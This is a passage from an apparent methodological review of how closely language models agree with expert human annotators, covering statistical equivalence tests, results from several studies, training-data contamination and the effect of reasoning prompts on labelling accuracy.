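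| A | 12 | 8 | 80 | 0.09 | 0.0003 |
| B | 10 | 10 | 80 | 0.014 | below 0.0001 |
| C | 15 | 7 | 78 | 0.33 | 0.006 |

Each of the three tests could produce a false win, so the researcher applies the Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure. It keeps the expected share of false wins among all wins at or below 5%, even when the tests depend on each other, as they do here because the experts score one another. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares them with increasing thresholds, which for three tests are 0.009, 0.018 and 0.027. The test with the largest p-value below its threshold counts as a win, as do all tests with smaller p-values. At ε = 0.1 no test qualifies, so the winning rate is 0 and the model fails. The result for B, with a p-value of 0.014, would have counted as a win without the correction, but it is above the 0.009 threshold. At ε = 0.2 all three tests qualify,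 so the winning rate is 1 and the model passes.

A's lead was only 0.04, well within the allowance, but 100 texts were too few to confirm that the true lead was within it. The failure at 0.1 therefore does not show that the model is too far behind. If the proportions stayed the same on 300 texts, the model would win against A and B and pass at 0.1.

Calderon and colleagues recommend an ε of 0.2 for expert annotators, 0.15 for skilled annotators such as trained students, and 0.1 for crowd workers. To choose between models, they use the average of ρᶠ over all the experts, which is 0.88 here, because the winning rate is coarse and depends on ε.

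A pass applies only to the label tested. On images of skin lesions, all the models that Calderon and colleagues tested passed on colour features but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. A codebook with ten codes therefore needs ten separate tests, with a correction for multiple testing across all of them.

### Testing whether a model is indistinguishable from a person

In *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, He, Leng and colleagues (2025) set a stricter criterion, that replacing a person with a model should leave the agreement within a group practically unchanged. They calculate Krippendorff's alpha for a group of people, then swap each person in turn for the model and recalculate it. They repeat this on hundreds of bootstrap samples to see how much alpha varies. Two one-sided tests then check that alpha has neither fallen nor risen by more than a set margin. Both must be significant,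 so the larger p-value determines the result. The margin is the difference in alpha between two separate groups of people who labelled the same texts, multiplied by a fraction that the researcher chooses.

The model, GPT-4o mini, passed on film ratings and failed on the truthfulness of politicians' statements.

| | Film ratings | Truthfulness of statements |
|---|---|---|
| People in the group | 19 | 43 |
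| Alpha, people only | 0.199 | 0.098 |
| Alpha with the model swapped in | 0.199 | 0.100 |
| Alpha with random labels swapped in | 0.164 | 0.090 |
| Margin | 0.025 | 0.034 |
| Larger p-value | 0.004 | 0.155 |

He and colleagues attribute the difference to the tasks. A model can learn common tastes in films from its training text, while fact-checking takes knowledge and evidence, and the model avoided the labels at either end of the truthfulness scale. Their test is weak evidence for this explanation, though it may be true. Swapping in the model changed alpha on the truthfulness task by only 0.002. The model failed the test because the estimates were noisy, with the margin's standard deviation over ten runs at 0.030, almost as large as the margin itself. Replacing one person in a group of 43 hardly changes alpha, and even random labels lowered it by only 0.008.

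The people in the truthfulness task were also crowd workers who agreed with each other little more than chance would predict, so a model that judged every statement correctly might still have matched them poorly. The film task was not annotation in the sense used here either, because the prompt told the model to rate films as an average viewer would, without a codebook.

Another statistical problem is that the standard error in the published formula shrinks as the researcher draws more bootstrap samples, although resampling adds no new texts. On the film ratings, the p-values tended to fall as the number of samples rose.

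Equivalence testing suits studies that need to reproduce how people vary, such as simulations of survey respondents. It suits annotation less well because a model can fail for being more consistent than the experts. Omar and colleagues showed this with simulated annotators whose true accuracy they controlled. In their own one-sided test, models more accurate than the simulated people passed 98% of the time. When they also required that alpha not rise too much, the figure dropped to 3%.

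### The allowance can decide the verdict

In the worked example, the same labels fail at ε = 0.1 and pass at 0.2. Calderon and colleagues found a similar pattern in real data, where the models they examined failed on almost every dataset below 0.05 and passed on almost every one above 0.3. The recommended values lie between these two, where the choice of ε affects the result most. The largest recommended value is for comparisons with experts, whose labels researchers usually use when mistakes have serious consequences. Calderon and colleagues defend this by arguing that experts are expensive and tend to agree more, which makes them harder to match, and that any value is valid if the researcher can justify it.

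An allowance of 0.2 is very generous when a program ties with the experts on most texts. Suppose that three experts agree on all of 100 news reports, 10 of which describe a protest. A program that always answers "no protest" ties with each expert on 90 reports and loses on 10. Each expert's lead is 0.10 and the p-value at ε = 0.2 is about 0.0006, so the program passes against all three experts even though its kappa is 0.

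Calderon and colleagues met this problem when experts rated how consistent summaries were with their source articles. The most common rating was the top score, given to 89% of summaries. Mistral-v3, a small model that also gave nearly every summary the top score, passed the test on this criterion. They propose weighting each text by the inverse of its label's frequency, so that every class counts equally. With this weighting, the experts' lead in the protest example would be 0.5 and the program would fail.

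Omar and colleagues, who include all three researchers who proposed the original test, now use a margin that depends on how much the people disagree. With three labels per text, the model may lower alpha by at most 0.1 × (1 − human alpha). The margin is 0.013 for the image captions, where human alpha was 0.87, and 0.06 for a task with a human alpha of 0.4. The factor of 0.1 is still a choice, which they based on simulations. With 200 texts, simulated models that were less accurate than the people passed less than 5% of the time. They also checked the test on an image-classification dataset with known correct answers. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

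Whichever test they use, researchers should set the allowance before they see the results. They can also publish the expert's lead with its uncertainty so that readers can apply their own allowance. Expert A's lead is 0.04, with a 95% interval from about −0.05 to 0.13.

### What if there are not three experts?

Both tests need several people to label the same texts, but many projects have only one expert. The alt-test can run with two people, but with no consensus to compare against, it shows only whether the model matches one person more closely than the other person does. The test of He and colleagues needs at least 80 texts and two separate groups of annotators, so at least four people. The newer test by Omar and colleagues needs three labels per text, but different people can label different texts. This helps large crowdsourced projects more than a team with a single specialist.

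When only one expert is available, Calderon and colleagues suggest treating the expert's labels as correct and recruiting non-experts, such as research assistants, to label the same texts. The test then shows whether the model reproduces the expert's labels as well as the assistants do. This is often the relevant comparison, because without the model the team would hire assistants. However, the model can pass easily if the assistants are weak, and Calderon and colleagues say the procedure cannot fully prevent this kind of misuse. They advise authors to describe their annotators in detail and publish the human labels. Passing this version of the test also gives no evidence that a second expert would have agreed with the first.

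Many teams could afford to have three experts each label the same 100 texts. This takes 300 labels, the same number as having one expert label 300 texts. The team would get less precise estimates of how the model performs on rare classes, but it would learn how much experts disagree.

### When matching the experts is the wrong goal

If experts disagree because the codebook is unclear, they should revise it and label again before anyone tests a model, since a model that matches confused labels is no use to the study. Omar and colleagues found that a model giving random labels could pass their test when human alpha was below 0.1, because the margin grows with human disagreement. They recommend testing only when human alpha is at least 0.2, which is a very low threshold for expert work. The truthfulness labels that He and colleagues used would not have met it.

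Annotators sometimes disagree for legitimate reasons, for example about whether a text is offensive. The alt-test gives higher scores to models that side with the majority, and a model that always gives the majority label gets the highest possible average advantage probability, 1. But a lone annotator who recognises a slur may be right. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to texts that even a single annotator flagged, or to annotators from the group concerned.

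Researchers can also run the test separately for each group of annotators. Omar and colleagues did this with safety ratings of chatbot conversations by 123 people, whom they divided into 13 overlapping groups by age, education, gender and race. Four models passed against the whole pool, but only one passed in every group, and the other three all failed among Latinx annotators. Those failures were narrow, and each model had 13 chances to fail, so the results justify collecting more labels from Latinx annotators but don't prove that the models misrepresent them.

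Tests of agreement with experts cannot detect mistakes that the model and the experts share. If all the experts misread an ambiguous rule in the same way and the model does too, the model passes. Finding such errors requires evidence beyond the original labels, such as police records of which reported gatherings were protests, or labels from an expert on another team who uses the same codebook but doesn't share the first team's habits.

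## How closely do current models agree with experts?

On many tasks, recent models agree with careful human coders about as closely as those coders agree with one another. That level of agreement can range from almost perfect to little better than chance, depending on the task. On other tasks, models still do much worse than experts.

### Fourteen political science tasks

Nakamura and colleagues took one concept from each of 14 published political science studies, such as whether a campaign message attacks an opponent or whether a World Bank loan condition concerns fiscal policy. Thirteen of the studies came from three leading journals. The team chose the fourteenth, on UN speeches that treat climate change as a security issue, as a hard case because the concept is probably rare in models' training data. For each concept, they drew 100 random texts from the original corpus and wrote a yes-no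 codebook from the published article, using GPT-5.5 to help draft it.

The three researchers, all doctoral students trained in political science, labelled the 1,400 texts without discussing them. Thirteen models, from Mistral 7B (May 2024) to GPT-5.5 (April 2026), labelled the same texts with the same codebooks. The team also gave each of 165 US crowd workers 20 texts from one study. Half were texts on which the models agreed most, and half were texts on which they agreed least.

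Krippendorff's alpha among the students ranged from 0.87 for negative campaigning to −0.02 for emotive rhetoric in parliament. Nakamura and colleagues split the tasks at an alpha of 0.4, which put seven in each group.

| | Higher human agreement | Lower human agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha, students with each other | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Alpha, models with students (without Mistral 7B) | 0.47 to 0.64 | 0.29 to 0.44 |
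| Model matches a student when the other two students agree | 89% | 81% |
| Model matches a student when the other two disagree | 66% | 65% |
| Disagreement among models, students unanimous | 0.075 | 0.085 |
| Disagreement among models, students split | 0.250 | 0.239 |

Mistral 7B did worse than the other twelve models. Crowd workers agreed with the students less than the models did in both groups.

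The models seem to exceed the students' agreement on the lower seven tasks, but the sorting probably accounts for part of that. Alpha is noisy on 100 texts, so a task on which the students happened to disagree more than usual was more likely to end up in the lower group. Across all 14 tasks, the students' average alpha is 0.45, and the averages of the twelve stronger models fall between 0.38 and 0.54.

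These figures are low. The students' alpha reached Krippendorff's minimum of 0.667 on only three of the 14 tasks. Rare labels explain some of the other low alphas. On one task, the students agreed on 90% of texts yet had an alpha of 0.37. But they agreed on only 53% of texts for emotive rhetoric, so matching their labels does not show that a model can measure it.

### The texts that divide people also divide models

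To find out where the disagreements occur, Nakamura and colleagues left out one student at a time and compared each model with that student, separating texts on which the other two students agreed from texts on which they disagreed. When the other two disagree on a yes-no label, the student left out must side with one of them, so that student's answer is the majority answer. The 66% and 65% in the table are therefore how often models gave the majority answer on texts that split the students, compared with 50% for guessing.

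The models also disagreed more with one another on those texts. The last two rows of the table give Gini impurity, 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that answered yes. It is 0 when all 13 models agree and 0.26 when two of them dissent. Even on texts that split the students, the typical disagreement was equivalent to two of the 13 models dissenting. A team that sent experts only the texts on which models disagree would probably miss some that experts would dispute.

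The researchers then asked five political scientists with doctorates, all specialists in the topics, to label 20 texts each from the UN speeches or the loan conditions. On texts where the models agreed most, the specialists agreed with each other 93% of the time and with the models 90%. On texts where the models agreed least, the figures were 60% and 56%. The researchers had chosen the texts by how much the models disagreed, which explains some of the drop in the models' agreement with the specialists. It doesn't explain the drop among the specialists themselves, which is therefore better evidence that some texts are hard for everyone, though there were only 40 texts.

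Because of these results, Nakamura and colleagues do not automatically count a mismatch with a single human label as the model's error. Their "ambiguity-aware bounds" apply the same idea to later statistical analysis.

### What one clearer codebook changed

If unclear rules cause much of the disagreement, clearer rules should reduce it. Nakamura and colleagues tested this on one of their worst tasks, which asks whether a text advising a US president during a Cold War crisis discusses the adversary's domestic politics. They rewrote the codebook with sharper definitions, explicit rules on what to include and exclude, and guidance for mixed cases. Everyone then relabelled the same 100 texts.

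Alpha among the students rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Several recent models reached an alpha of 0.54 to 0.64 with the students, but the two smallest, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, did worse than before. Longer instructions may be harder for weak models to follow.

The students had written the new rules themselves, after labelling the same texts once. Some of their gain may come from remembering the texts or from agreeing on the rules while drafting them. The models had no such memory, so their improvement is better evidence that the written codebook helped. But the new rules may fit those 100 texts better than they would fit other texts, and the result comes from only one codebook.

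### How strong was the human benchmark?

The students had no training on the codebooks, no pilot round and no discussion of hard cases. Nakamura and colleagues chose this so that people and models would work from the same information, and they acknowledge that a trained team would probably agree more. Their result therefore shows that models match attentive newcomers to a codebook, which is easier than matching experts who have used it for months. The codebooks were also reconstructions, partly written by one of the tested models, and a model may follow its own phrasing easily.

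Two checks address these worries. For three of the studies, the original coders' labels were available, and the students disagreed with those coders no more than with one another. The researchers also repeated the comparison on three other datasets with detailed codebooks written by the original research teams. On a task with three categories, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the original coders at an alpha of about 0.44, compared with 0.45 among the coders themselves. On a task of judging whether a sentence expresses nostalgia, GPT-5.5 reached 0.54 and Gemma 3-27B, an open-weight model, reached 0.57, compared with 0.56 among the original coders.

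The third dataset covered political violence in Pakistan and used the 12-category codebook that Halterman and Keith had adapted. In their tests, small models had trouble following such codebooks. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the original labels at 0.64 and 0.67, while the three students averaged 0.46. Much of the earlier trouble therefore seems to have come from using small models, although weaker models still lagged in the new tests.

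### Specialist labels in finance, medicine and law

In 2024, models did much worse on labels that require professional knowledge. Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Are Expert-Level Language Models Expert-Level Annotators?*, gave four models the annotation guidelines for six expert-labelled datasets, two each from finance, biomedicine and law. GPT-4o, the best of the four, matched the expert labels 68% of the time on average. It matched 82% when looking for particular clauses in contracts but only 44% when sorting passages of court decisions into seven functions, such as the facts or the reasoning. Having three models vote or discuss their answers gave slightly better results than the average single model, but did not beat the best one.

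Tseng and colleagues describe the models as 32% to 43% behind human experts. They got those figures by subtracting the models' accuracy from 100%, which assumes that an expert would score 100%. A second lawyer would probably have disagreed with some of the labels, and the study does not measure how many. Still, the low scores on some datasets show that a model could know a field well enough to pass its exams and yet annotate poorly in it. All four models are well out of date, and the researchers put little effort into improving the prompts, so the percentages are weak evidence of what current models can do.

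A more recent study, *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026), gives similar reason for caution in medicine, though labelling was only a side task. The task was to sort wrong answers to medical exam questions by cause, separating missing knowledge from faulty reasoning. Two fourth-year clinical students reached a kappa of 0.61 with each other, while a version of Claude Haiku reached 0.30. The model was small, and the students also found the two causes hard to tell apart.

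### Evaluative language in TED talks

Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, used categories from Appraisal theory, a linguistic account of how people express evaluations. Affect covers feelings, Judgement covers people's character and behaviour, and Appreciation covers things and events. Twenty-four linguistics students labelled sentences from TED talks, and a trained linguist labelled 440 of them as a reference for evaluating three open-weight models.

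| | Affect | Judgement | Appreciation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students with each other | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Students and linguist together | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Models with linguist | 0.37 to 0.47 | 0.23 to 0.33 | 0.30 to 0.33 |

All the values are alphas, and none is high enough for research. But the models agreed more closely with the linguist than the students did in every category. They often chose Affect, including for many sentences the linguist had labelled Judgement or Appreciation.

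The students' disagreements show why the task is hard. For the sentence "I think it's been a weird 100 years", one student chose Appreciation because the speaker is evaluating a period of time, while another chose Judgement. The guidelines did not specify whether to label what a sentence states or what it implies, and a sentence could contain several evaluations. No second trained linguist labelled the sentences, so the study does not show how well a competent annotator could do.

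### Stories, laboratory tests and replies to disagreement

Other studies from 2026 come from fields with more concrete labels. In *LLMs for automatic annotation of Mandarin narrative transcripts*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used a standard storytelling test in which children and adults told a story in Mandarin from a series of pictures. Annotators recorded which of 17 story elements each person included, such as a character's goal, the attempt to reach it and the outcome. Two trained annotators reached a kappa of 0.87 with each other on 64 stories. DeepSeek-R1, the best of four models, had an average kappa of 0.79 with the two annotators.

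Agreement varied widely between story elements. DeepSeek-R1's kappa was 0.97 for the time of the story, usually given in a phrase such as "one day", but 0.63 for attempts. The two human annotators also agreed least on attempts, with a kappa of 0.73. In one story, the child "wanted to reach for the balloon", which is a goal because nothing has happened yet. Another model, Qwen3, labelled it as both a goal and an attempt, apparently because of the verb. It also recorded that the dog had noticed some sausages when the storyteller had only said that a child was carrying them.

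Human annotators agreed with each other most on stories told by young adults, with a kappa of 0.91, while DeepSeek-R1 had its lowest agreement on these stories, 0.69. This gap suggests that the models were making mistakes of their own, since the stories were clear to people. Young adults used more varied vocabulary and put several story elements into one sentence. But there were only three young adults, who told two stories each.

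van Weesep, Tedoldi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Annotate Bioassay Metadata to Improve Data Readiness?*, asked seven models to classify records of bioassays, which are laboratory tests of how substances affect living systems. The models had to decide, for instance, whether a test used whole cells, isolated biochemical components or living organisms. On 1,097 records their majority vote matched the label in ChEMBL, a large curated database, 96% of the time. On a smaller set of records from PubChem, another public database, the vote matched labels supplied by third parties 65% of the time, but matched labels that specialists had checked against the original experiments 86% of the time.

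The 65% reflects differences in labelling conventions as well as model errors. ChEMBL and the specialist-checked labels themselves differed on 24 of 236 records. Kappa between any two models was above 0.9 on the ChEMBL records, but this shows only that the models behaved alike. For one test on the malaria parasite, several models quoted the evidence that the parasite is a single-celled organism but labelled the test cell-based, although the classification counts tests on single-celled organisms as organism-based.

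A senior curator made similar mistakes. Van Weesep and colleagues picked 17 records, mostly ones where the models disagreed with existing labels, and had the curator label them. The curator agreed with the models at once on six, and on six more after seeing their evidence. One of the revised labels was for a test on the yeast *Candida albicans*. The curator had trusted the test's title, which described it as cell-based, and overlooked the rule on single-celled organisms. Seeing a model's reasoning can also lead an expert to a wrong answer, so the six immediate agreements are stronger evidence that the models were right.

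The third study, *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026), used Llama 3.3 70B to label other AI models' replies to users who told them they were wrong. It labelled the replies on four scales, including whether the reply kept its original claim and what support it gave. Its kappa with one expert averaged 0.67 on 320 replies, while two experts reached 0.58 with each other on 100 of them. The model reached 0.94 on whether a reply contained an explicit apology, and the experts reached 0.91.

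Agreement was lowest on whether a reply had maintained, modified, abandoned or replaced its claim. Kappa was 0.52 between model and expert, and 0.54 between the experts. Alnasser and colleagues infer that the fine distinctions are hard for people and models alike. Both kappas rose to 0.67 when they merged the four answers into two, keeping or dropping the claim, which supports this inference.

Shared difficulty does not explain all of the disagreement. The model matched the experts only 45% of the time on replies where both experts chose the same one of the four answers, which should have been the easy cases. Although the kappas of 0.52 and 0.54 are almost identical, the model evidently distinguished between the four answers differently from the experts.

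### Judging research proposals

The tasks so far came with written categories. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) instead tests whether models share experts' preferences. Given a pair of AI safety research proposals, a model has to pick the one that experienced researchers preferred. The researchers who supplied the reference labels scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 pairs for which the researchers reported strong confidence in their labels.

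Experienced researchers agree on an estimated 77% of these pairs. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the reference on 60%. Guessing would give 50%, so the researchers achieved 54% of the possible improvement over chance and the model achieved 20%.

A program that guessed on all 92 pairs would score between about 40% and 60% in 19 of 20 runs, so Fable 5's score of 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. The gap between that score and the researchers' 77% is less likely to be due to chance, because a model that agreed with the reference as often as the researchers do would very rarely score as low as 60%.

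Baig and colleagues designed the test to track whether models could help automate safety research, where people often cannot quickly check whether an idea was good. The test might underestimate how well both people and models can judge proposals. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* estimated that people spent only about ten minutes per proposal, and pointed out that Fable 5 used little text for reasoning and had no web search. With more time, the researchers might also prefer different proposals.

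### What separates the high scores from the low ones

The table compares the clearest cases. The figures come from different models and use different measures, so only large gaps between them mean much.

| Task | Model with people | People with each other |
|---|---|---|
| When a story takes place (Zhao and colleagues) | κ 0.97 | κ 1.00 |
| Whether a reply apologises (Alnasser and colleagues) | κ 0.94 | κ 0.91 |
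| All 17 story elements (Zhao and colleagues) | κ 0.79 | κ 0.87 |
| A character's attempt (Zhao and colleagues) | κ 0.63 | κ 0.73 |
| How far a reply revises its claim (Alnasser and colleagues) | κ 0.52 | κ 0.54 |
| Judgement in TED talks (Imamovic and colleagues) | α 0.23 to 0.33 | α 0.19, students only |
| Preferred research proposal (Baig and colleagues) | 60% | 77% |

Models agree with experts most when the answer appears in the words of the text. An annotator can easily tell that a reply apologises if it contains "I apologise". Telling an attempt from a goal is harder, because the annotator has to work out whether an action has begun, and verbs such as "reach" appear in descriptions of both. Models and people both do worse on these labels, though not always to the same degree. Researchers can often raise agreement by splitting a task. For example, whether a reply keeps or drops its claim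 is easier to label than how much the claim changes.

The codebook matters most where its definitions depart from everyday usage. When van Weesep and colleagues removed the definitions from their prompt and left only the category names, 3% to 11% of the labels from the three commercial models changed. Some of the changes increased agreement with the reference labels, which may themselves follow the ordinary meaning of the names. In the Cold War example, sharper rules helped people as much as models. But rules can only settle questions their writers anticipated, and nobody has written rules for what makes a research proposal promising.

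The effect of specialist knowledge is harder to isolate. Bioassay records are highly technical, yet models classified the common types well because the records usually describe the materials and methods. The medical reasoning task and the court decisions require knowledge that the text does not supply. This may explain why models did worse on them, although both studies used older or smaller models. A fair test would give the same strong model two tasks from one specialist field, one where the text states the answer and one where it does not, and would measure how well two specialists agree on each.

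### Labels that the model may have seen before

A model can also score highly because it has memorized the labels. Language models are trained on enormous collections of web text, which may include the labelled datasets that researchers later use to test them. This is called contamination. A model trained on a tweet and its published label may reproduce the label without applying the codebook, and its score will then overstate how well it would label the researcher's unlabelled texts.

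Pangakis and Wolken tried to avoid this by testing GPT-4 on 27 tasks from 11 datasets that were password-protected or available on request. Its results on 1,000 texts per task varied widely.

| Measure | Lowest task | Median task | Highest task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Precision | 0.03 | 0.65 | 0.96 |
| Recall | 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| F1 | 0.06 | 0.71 | 0.97 |

On nine of the 27 tasks, GPT-4 missed more than half of the true cases, produced more false positives than true positives, or both. Its F1 scores on two tasks from the same collection of political speeches were 0.26 and 0.81, so a good result on one label is weak evidence about another, even in the same texts. GPT-4 did best on tasks that resembled summarising and worse on those that needed cultural knowledge or conversational context.

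Pangakis and Wolken suggest that their scores may be lower than those in earlier studies because GPT-4 could not have memorised the labels. They cannot be certain, since their tasks may have been harder. Isolating the effect of memorisation would require comparing datasets of similar difficulty from before and after a model's training. Pangakis and Wolken cite Li and Flanigan (2023), who made a before-and-after comparison and concluded that contamination was widespread.

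Contamination usually raises scores, so it cannot explain the low scores Tseng and colleagues reported on public datasets. It could explain some of the high agreement on political violence in Pakistan, where the original labels come from a dataset described in 2015. The bioassay labels are public too, and a model may have learned ChEMBL's labelling conventions along with its records.

The main result of Nakamura and colleagues does not have this problem. They drafted their codebooks with the help of GPT-5.5, the newest of the 13 models in the study, so the students' labels cannot have been in any model's training data. The original articles and some of the texts may have been, and could have taught the models the concepts. Any team that labels its own texts has the same protection, unless it publishes the labels and then uses them to test a model trained later.

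## Do labels improve when the model reasons first?

Asking a model to reason about a text before labelling it has mostly produced small, inconsistent gains, and it has often lowered agreement with human labels. Many guides recommend it because reasoning greatly improves models' answers in mathematics and logic. Models trained to reason have done better on labelling that requires applying long, detailed guidelines.

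### Why the order of label and reasoning matters

Reasoning can influence a label only if the model writes the reasoning first. Let x be the prompt and the text to be labeled, z the reasoning and y the label. A model that gives the label first draws y from P(y | x), whereas a model that reasons first draws z from P(z | x) and then y from P(y | x, z).

A change of output format can put the label before the reasoning without anyone noticing. In the goal-setting study by Fang and colleagues, the model's free-form answer gave the analysis before the score, but the structured form put the score first. The example dialogue, about geography, got the same score both times, so it does not show whether the order affected the score. Putting the reasoning field first would take no extra effort and would let the analysis affect the score.

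Field order matters less for a reasoning model, which works through the text before it fills in any field. It may also matter less for diffusion language models, which do not have to write from left to right, so the order of their output need not match the order of their reasoning. *Thinking Out of Order* (2026) compares reasoning-first and answer-first prompts in these models.

Even when the reasoning comes first, the label may not depend on it. A model may choose an answer early and use the rest of its reasoning to justify it. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) addresses this concern. A fluent explanation is also weak evidence that a label is right. *Finding Errors Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of sentiment towards named people and organisations, tested whether the explanation and other fields returned with a label helped to check it, and found no reliable gain.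 Explanations still help to find faults in a prompt, as they did in the goal-setting study.

### Asking a model to reason

A reasoning model already reasons step by step without being told to, so testing the effect of a chain-of-thought instruction, such as "Let's think step by step", does not measure the value of the model's training.

McLaren, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Magic Words or Methodical Work?*, tested the instruction on six open-weight models of 20 to 72 billion parameters, three of them reasoning models. The models labelled four sets of political texts that people had already coded:

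| Task | Texts | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers' approval in debates of EU finance ministers | 1,110 | 1 to 5 |
| Whether European Parliament speeches present the effects of climate change as near or distant | 1,037 sentences | Three questions in sequence |
| Tone of newspaper passages about the US economy | 420 | Positive or negative |
| Topic of New Zealand parliamentary speeches | 4,165 | Eight topics |

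The team fixed the codebooks and examples before running any model, and used the same hardware and level of compression throughout. The chain-of-thought version added a passage beginning "I'll think through this step by step" to the standard prompt. Scores are macro F1, the average of the labels' F1 scores.

Asking the models to reason first barely changed F1 on average, but some individual changes were large. Llama 3.1 rose from 0.57 to 0.64 on the climate task, while DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, fell from 0.71 to 0.47 on the economic task. GPT OSS and Qwen 3 are also reasoning models, but GPT OSS improved slightly on average and did worse on the approval task, and Qwen 3 hardly changed. The instruction's redundancy for models that already reason therefore explains only part of the pattern.

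The two largest changes should be read with caution. Only about 112 of the climate sentences mention environmental impacts, and the near-or-distant question applies to about 45 of those, so a few sentences could account for much of Llama's gain. DeepSeek R1 scored 0.47 on the economic task, where coin-tossing would score about 0.49. Reasoning errors on some hard passages would probably not lower a score that far. Software may have been unable to read many of the answers, since this model often did not follow the required output format in other runs.

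Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2025) followed up their earlier work on finance, law and biomedicine in *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators*. They gave the models 200 texts from each of five expert-labelled datasets, along with the original annotation guidelines. Chain-of-thought prompting lowered the average accuracy of all four non-reasoning models.

| Model | Label only | Chain-of-thought |
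|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 64.2% | 62.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 65.3% | 63.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 68.7% | 67.3% |
| GPT-4o | 67.8% | 67.4% |

On 1,000 texts, these losses amount to 4 to 17 labels per model. They are too small to show that reasoning makes labels worse, but they are evidence against a large benefit.

Tseng and colleagues also tried two methods that use more computation on Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o. In self-refinement, the model drafts an answer, criticises it and revises it. This slightly lowered both models' scores. In self-consistency, the model reasons through the same text five times with some randomness, and the most common label is used. This raised accuracy by 0.2 points for Gemini and 0.7 for GPT-4o. Voting makes labels more stable. If each run gives a particular label with probability 0.7 and the runs are independent, the majority of five gives it with probability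 0.84. But voting also favours the model's most likely label when that label is wrong.

The largest comparison comes from medicine. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested 95 models on 87 tasks in nine languages, using health records, case reports and online consultations. Each model answered once with a prompt that asked for the answer alone and once with a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning first. Average scores were lower with reasoning for 82 of the 95 models. GPT-4o lost 3.5 points, DeepSeek-R1 lost 2.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 1.6. Of the 13 models that improved, ten gained less than a point. Weaker models lost more. Scores also fell with reasoning when four of the models were tested on four reworded pairs of prompts.

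Only some of these tasks resemble annotation. In others, the model extracts events, answers questions or writes summaries, and Wu and colleagues scored the last two by how many words the output shared with a reference. A model that reasons at length first might word its summary differently and score lower even if the summary is just as correct. The study is therefore better evidence that reasoning prompts are a poor default for clinical text than of how much they worsen labels.

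### Where reasoning has helped

*TextReasoningBench* (Guo, Zhang and Qin, 2026) compared direct answers with six reasoning methods for classifying news topics, question types, film-review sentiment, irony and sarcasm. It ran every combination five times on models that included GPT-5.2. On the five large models, ordinary chain-of-thought prompting raised macro F1 by about half a point out of 100 on average. All of that gain came from DeepSeek-V3.2, and the average score of the other four fell slightly.

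A version that allowed much longer reasoning, up to 2,048 tokens instead of 512, gained more. The average gain was 3.8 points on irony and sarcasm but only 0.6 on the other three tasks. Even on sarcasm, where the average gain was largest, results differed sharply between models:

| Model, sarcasm task (macro F1) | Direct answer | Chain-of-thought | Longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
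| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.61 |

Reasoning can plausibly improve labels more for sarcasm than for news topics, because the literal words of a sarcastic remark point to the wrong label. A news story about football usually contains the words that identify its topic. However, the prompts listed only the names of the labels, so these experiments provide little evidence about applying a codebook.

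The effect of reasoning can also depend on the output format and the length of the text. Sampath, Aran and Mower Provost (2025), in *SEER*, asked open models to find the phrases that express emotion in a text. Chain-of-thought prompting made most models worse when they had to list the phrases from a single sentence. When they had to copy out the sentence and mark the phrases in place, it helped or made little difference. With passages of five sentences, it helped many models even when they only had to list the phrases.

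Labels improved most consistently when models trained to reason did more reasoning. In *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation*, Kim, Kim and Aizawa (2026) had models mark diseases, chemicals and other entities in biomedical abstracts, following the guidelines written for the original human annotators. They counted a mark as correct only if its type and its exact start and end matched the expert's. They compared two settings for each model family on 100 abstracts per dataset.

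| Dataset | GPT-5, low to high effort | Gemini 2.5 Pro, minimum to maximum | DeepSeek, chat to reasoning version |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCBI Disease | 0.69 to 0.73 | 0.48 to 0.63 | 0.29 to 0.55 |
| BC5CDR | 0.78 to 0.85 | 0.70 to 0.76 | 0.57 to 0.64 |
| BioRED | 0.72 to 0.76 | 0.66 to 0.67 | 0.43 to 0.53 |

F1 rose with more reasoning in all nine comparisons, by 0.01 to 0.26. The guidelines contain many rules about where a mention begins and what to exclude, and a model that reasons first can check a candidate against each one. Kim and colleagues found a similar but weaker advantage without the guidelines. They call the lower settings non-reasoning, but GPT-5 still reasons at low effort, so its results compare less reasoning with more. Revising the guidelines raised F1 less, typically by 0.01 to 0.03.

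Tseng and colleagues saw much less benefit from reasoning models. They compared two of them, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking switched on, with the best of their other models. The reasoning models tended to score slightly higher, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of four sets of comparisons, and in that set on two of the five datasets.

Their test could easily have missed a useful gain. McNemar's test looks only at texts that one model labels correctly and the other does not. If there were 30 such texts among 200, the better model would have to label 21 of them correctly to reach significance at the 5% level, which is a lead of six percentage points in accuracy. Comparing against the best of several models also favours the side with more models. Because the models on the two sides differ in more than reasoning, the comparison is a weaker test of reasoning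 than the one by Kim and colleagues, who mostly changed a setting within one model.

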